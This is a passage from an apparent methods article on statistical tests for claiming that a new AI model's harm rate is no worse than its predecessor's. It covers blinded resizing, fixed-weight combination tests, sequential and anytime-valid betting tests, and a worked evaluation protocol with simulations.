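The excess arises because the weight of stage one in the final result depends on stage-one data. Evaluators can remove this dependence by testing each stage separately and combining the two results with weights they fixed in advance. For each stage, they subtract the observed difference from the margin and divide by that stage's standard error. This gives Z₁ and Z₂, where higher values support parity. They then compute

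Z = √w × Z₁ + √(1 − w) × Z₂

and claim parity if Z is above 1.645. The weight w is a number such as 0.4 that they wrote down before the run.

At the boundary, Z₁ has a standard normal distribution. Z₂ does too, whatever length the review sets for stage two, because the evaluators compute it only from new data and divide by the standard error for the number of runs they did. Z₂ is therefore independent of stage one. Since w is fixed, Z also has a standard normal distribution, and the false parity rate is 5%.

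The false parity rate stays controlled even if the reviewer guessed which model was ahead or saw the labels, as long as stage two always takes place and its runs are independent of stage one. The same is true when only the new model runs, so that the pooled count is just that model's count.

Glimm and Läuter proposed several methods for combining the stages or otherwise correcting the test, and proved that these methods have exactly the nominal error rate in superiority trials with normally distributed outcomes. Not all of these proofs hold when the margin is non-zero.

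- In a permutation test, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the treatment labels within each stage and checks how unusual the real result is among the shuffled ones. Shuffling leaves the pooled variance unchanged, so every shuffled version of the data would have led to the same sample size. With a margin, the analyst must first subtract the margin from one arm to make the arms alike. Shuffling the adjusted data does change the variance that the reviewer would have seen, so the proof fails. For yes-or-no outcomes, subtracting the margin does not make the arms alike in the first place.
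- Another of their methods weights the two stages by their actual sizes. This is exact in a superiority trial because the stage-one test statistic is independent of the pooled variance. At a non-zero margin the two are correlated. If the variance is known, this method is identical to the ordinary test and has the same excess.
- Fisher's method multiplies the p-values of the two stages and compares the product with a fixed threshold. It survives a non-zero margin for the same reason that fixed weights do, provided that each p-value comes from a test against the margin.

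In their simulations of superiority trials, Fisher's method typically reduced power by 3 to 4 percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 7. Fixed weights usually reduce power less, but the loss grows as the actual split between the stages moves away from the planned one. Our own figures below show the loss when the evaluators weight both stages equally (w = 0.5).

| Final size ÷ stage one | Loss, as a share of all runs |
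|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 3% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 10 | 20% |

Limits on the final size keep this loss small. If the final size must be between two and three times the size of stage one, a weight of 0.4 never wastes more than about 1% of the runs. The limits therefore preserve power while the weights control the error rate.

With fixed weights, runs from different stages can count unequally, so the combined test could occasionally support parity when an ordinary analysis of all the data does not. Evaluators who find this hard to defend can require both analyses to support parity, which can only lower the false parity rate. The weights correct the test but not the plain estimate of the difference, which remains slightly biased towards zero and needs a note about the bias.

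### Sequential and anytime-valid tests

The methods above add runs and test once. A group-sequential test allows several tests at planned points and makes each one stricter, so that the overall chance of a false claim is still 5%. With two equally spaced tests, Stuart Pocock's method raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 1.875 standard errors.

For two models with a 5% harm rate and a margin of 2 points, a fixed run needs 2,035 outputs per model. With two Pocock tests, the longest possible run needs about 2,255. But if the models are equally safe, the evaluators will claim parity at the halfway point about 62% of the time, so the average run needs only about 1,555. A group-sequential test can shorten the run when a parity claim is true, but it does not by itself correct a bad guess about the harm rate. If the evaluators also reset the maximum size from the pooled results, they still need one of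 the protections above.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to 206 models that answer questions about images. It compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the 50 best models, adding items in batches and testing after each batch. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the items. Adding an equivalence margin of 2 points greatly reduced the number of items needed for nearly identical models. The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed set of 1,200 items.

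They describe a run as stopping when the difference "falls within" the margin. But a parity claim requires the whole confidence interval, widened to allow for repeated testing, to lie below the margin, not just the observed difference. The method also requires independent items, an approximately normal statistic and a number of tests fixed in advance.

The normal approximation is doubtful when a run contains only a few harmful outputs. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) offers an alternative. When outcomes are discrete, as counts are, choosing the cut-offs is a finite optimisation problem that a computer can solve exactly.

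Anytime-valid tests let the evaluators stop whenever they like. The evaluators start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet against the null hypothesis on each new result, on terms that give no expected profit if the null hypothesis is true. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains that, in that case, Ville's inequality limits the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20. Evaluators who reject the null hypothesis only when the stake reaches 20 therefore have a false rejection rate of at most 5%, however often they look at the results.

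A parity test on shared prompts shows how this works. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least 2 points. We can bet against it by multiplying the stake after each prompt as follows:

| Result on the prompt | Stake multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Both outputs harmful, or neither | 1.006 |
| Only the predecessor's output harmful | 1.306 |
| Only the new model's output harmful | 0.706 |

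If the new model is exactly 2 points worse, these multipliers average 1, so the stake does not grow on average. If the models are equally safe and disagree on 6% of prompts, the stake grows by about 0.3% per prompt and reaches 20 after roughly 950 prompts on average. A fixed-size test needs 1,285 prompts for 90% power. But the number needed to reach 20 varies widely, and evaluators who want a 90% chance of reaching it must be prepared to run nearly 1,900. We chose these multipliers for a disagreement rate of 6%. An evaluator who does not know the rate would have to work out good bets as results come in, which takes more prompts.

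*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which examines whether models understand price charts, notes that evaluators who pay per query routinely stop early because of budgets, interim results or a provider's withdrawal of a model. Stopping early in this way makes ordinary fixed-size tests invalid. The paper's test items come in related groups, so the valid version of its betting test uses one score per group. Evaluators with clusters of similar harmful prompts would have to do the same.

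Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built an anytime-valid test of whether a changed model's behavior differs from the original's by more than a chosen tolerance. They removed the safety training from three models and looked for an increase in toxic text. Even for the altered versions closest to the originals, the test detected the change almost 80% of the time within 2,000 outputs, with false alarms below 5%. But this test's null hypothesis is that any change is within the tolerance, so the absence of an alarm does not establish parity. A parity claim needs the opposite null hypothesis, as in the betting example above.

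An anytime-valid test of a harm rate does not let evaluators choose prompts freely. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that lets an auditor choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any time. The test checks whether the system performs badly on some sizeable group of inputs, and can sometimes reach a result with as few as 20 cases. Zhou and colleagues warn that results from cases chosen this way cannot test a system's average performance. A harm rate is an average, so a red team that pursues each weakness it finds cannot use this method to show that a new model is no worse than its predecessor.

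### Fixing a generous size at the start

Evaluators can avoid all these corrections by choosing a size large enough for any plausible harm rate and never changing it. If they expect a rate of 5% but think it could be 10%, they can plan 3,855 runs per model. If the rate turns out to be 5%, they will have done about 3,640 more runs than necessary across both models. At one cent for each generated and graded output, the extra runs cost about $36. For most automated tests, that is less than the cost of designing and explaining a review.

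If an expert charges $50 to write and grade each case, the same waste costs $182,000. Waste is also expensive in long agent tasks, where a model may work for hours. Zhou and colleagues note that developers often test with only 10 to 50 cases when evaluation is expensive. With 50 cases per model and a harm rate of 5%, a non-inferiority test needs a margin of almost 13 points to reach 90% power, so no resizing rule can make a run this small support a claim with a margin of 2 points.

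Resizing is therefore most useful when runs cost too much to waste thousands of them, but evaluators can still afford thousands if necessary. The same can be true when a benchmark has a limited supply of independent prompts, because evaluators can use the prompts they save in a later test that the developer has not seen.

A large fixed-size run does not correct other faults, and it worsens the effect of a grader that misses harmful outputs, as in the earlier example.

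### A worked protocol for one comparison

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new model is no worse than its predecessor on a broad set of harmful requests. Past tests suggest a harm rate of about 5%, but the prompts are new and the rate could be twice as high. The protocol below, which is our own, combines fixed weights with limits on the final sample size and gives each model its own random sample of prompts.

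1. **Unit of analysis.** The evaluators decide what counts as one independent result. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a simulation that sends a million data packets in one run. It supplies one independent observation, not a million. Here each prompt must be a separate random draw. If the prompts come in clusters, the evaluators assign whole clusters to stage one or stage two and compute standard errors from cluster totals.
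2. **Margin.** The evaluators set m at 2 percentage points and explain why an increase smaller than that is acceptable. If an audit of the grader on both models' outputs gives a Youden's index of 0.9, they replace 2 points with 1.8 in every formula, which raises the required number of runs by about 23%. The figures below assume an accurate grader.
3. **Stage one.** The blinding program described earlier sends 1,000 prompts to each model in random order. Krishnamachari recommends random order for any such experiment, so that a change in conditions during the run does not affect one side more than the other.
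4. **Resizing rule.** The program computes the pooled harm rate p and sets the final size per model at n = 8.57 × 2p(1−p)/m². If the formula gives less than 2,000, the size is 2,000, and if it gives more than 4,000, the size is 4,000. Nobody sees the pooled rate or the new size.
5. **Stage two.** The program runs the remaining prompts, at least 1,000 per model.
6. **Test.** The program computes Z₁ and Z₂, using standard errors that assume a true difference equal to the margin, as in the Farrington–Manning test. The evaluators claim parity if √0.37 × Z₁ + √0.63 × Z₂ is above 1.645.

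The upper limit is four times the size of stage one. This is higher than Glimm and colleagues advise, but it is acceptable here because the fixed weights control the error rate. A weight of 0.37 suits this range and wastes at most about 2% of the runs.

For example, suppose stage one produces 62 harmful outputs from the predecessor and 68 from the new model. The program uses only the total, 130 out of 2,000, or 6.5%. The formula gives about 2,605 runs per model, so stage two has 1,605 per model. Stage two produces 104 harmful outputs from the predecessor and 109 from the new model. The observed increases are 0.6 percentage points in stage one and 0.31 in stage two, which give Z₁ = 1.27 and Z₂ = 1.92. The combined value is 0.608 × 1.27 + 0.794 × 1.92 = 2.30. This is above 1.645, so the evaluators can claim parity within 2 percentage points.

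The table shows what the protocol achieves if the models are equally safe.

| True harm rate of both models | Average final size per model | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | above 99% |
| 5% | about 2,100 | about 90% |
| 10% | about 3,800 | about 89% |
| 20% | 4,000 | about 72% |

A run fixed at 2,035 per model would have had 68% power at a harm rate of 10% and 48% at 20%.

Before collecting any data, the evaluators simulate the whole protocol at the boundary. They choose a harm rate for the predecessor, add 2 percentage points for the new model, and draw random counts of harmful outputs for stage one. They then apply the resizing rule and its limits, draw the counts for stage two, run the test, and record whether it leads to a parity claim. Each simulation needs only four random counts, so a computer can run a million quickly. The share that ends in a parity claim estimates the false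 parity rate, with a random error of about ±0.04 percentage points for a million simulations.

The evaluators repeat the simulation for predecessor rates from perhaps 0.5% to 20%, because they do not know the true rate. The lowest rates need the most attention because the normal approximation behind Z₁ may be poor when there are few harmful outputs. At 0.5%, stage one contains only about 5 from the predecessor. If the highest simulated false parity rate is above 5%, they raise the cut-off of 1.645 slightly and simulate again with new random numbers.

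They can also simulate the ordinary test, which combines all the data as if the size had been fixed. We estimate that blinded resizing within these limits would add at most about 0.05 percentage points to its false parity rate. The excess is large only when a few dozen harmful outputs are enough for the whole run. But in those cases the formula gives fewer than 2,000 runs per model, so the lower limit applies and the final size hardly varies.

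An evaluator who trusts the blinding could therefore use the ordinary test with the same limits. The combined test's fixed weights protect against a reviewer who learns which model is ahead and departs from the formula. In the worst case, such a reviewer could raise the ordinary test's false parity rate to about 6.1% while staying within the limits, but the combined test's rate would stay at about 5%.

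The simulation should also include faults the evaluators suspect in their setup, such as clustered prompts or a grader that misses some harmful outputs. Either can add far more false claims than the resizing rule does, and the evaluators can still change the design at this stage. After settling the design, they publish the dated protocol and simulation code before running the first prompt.
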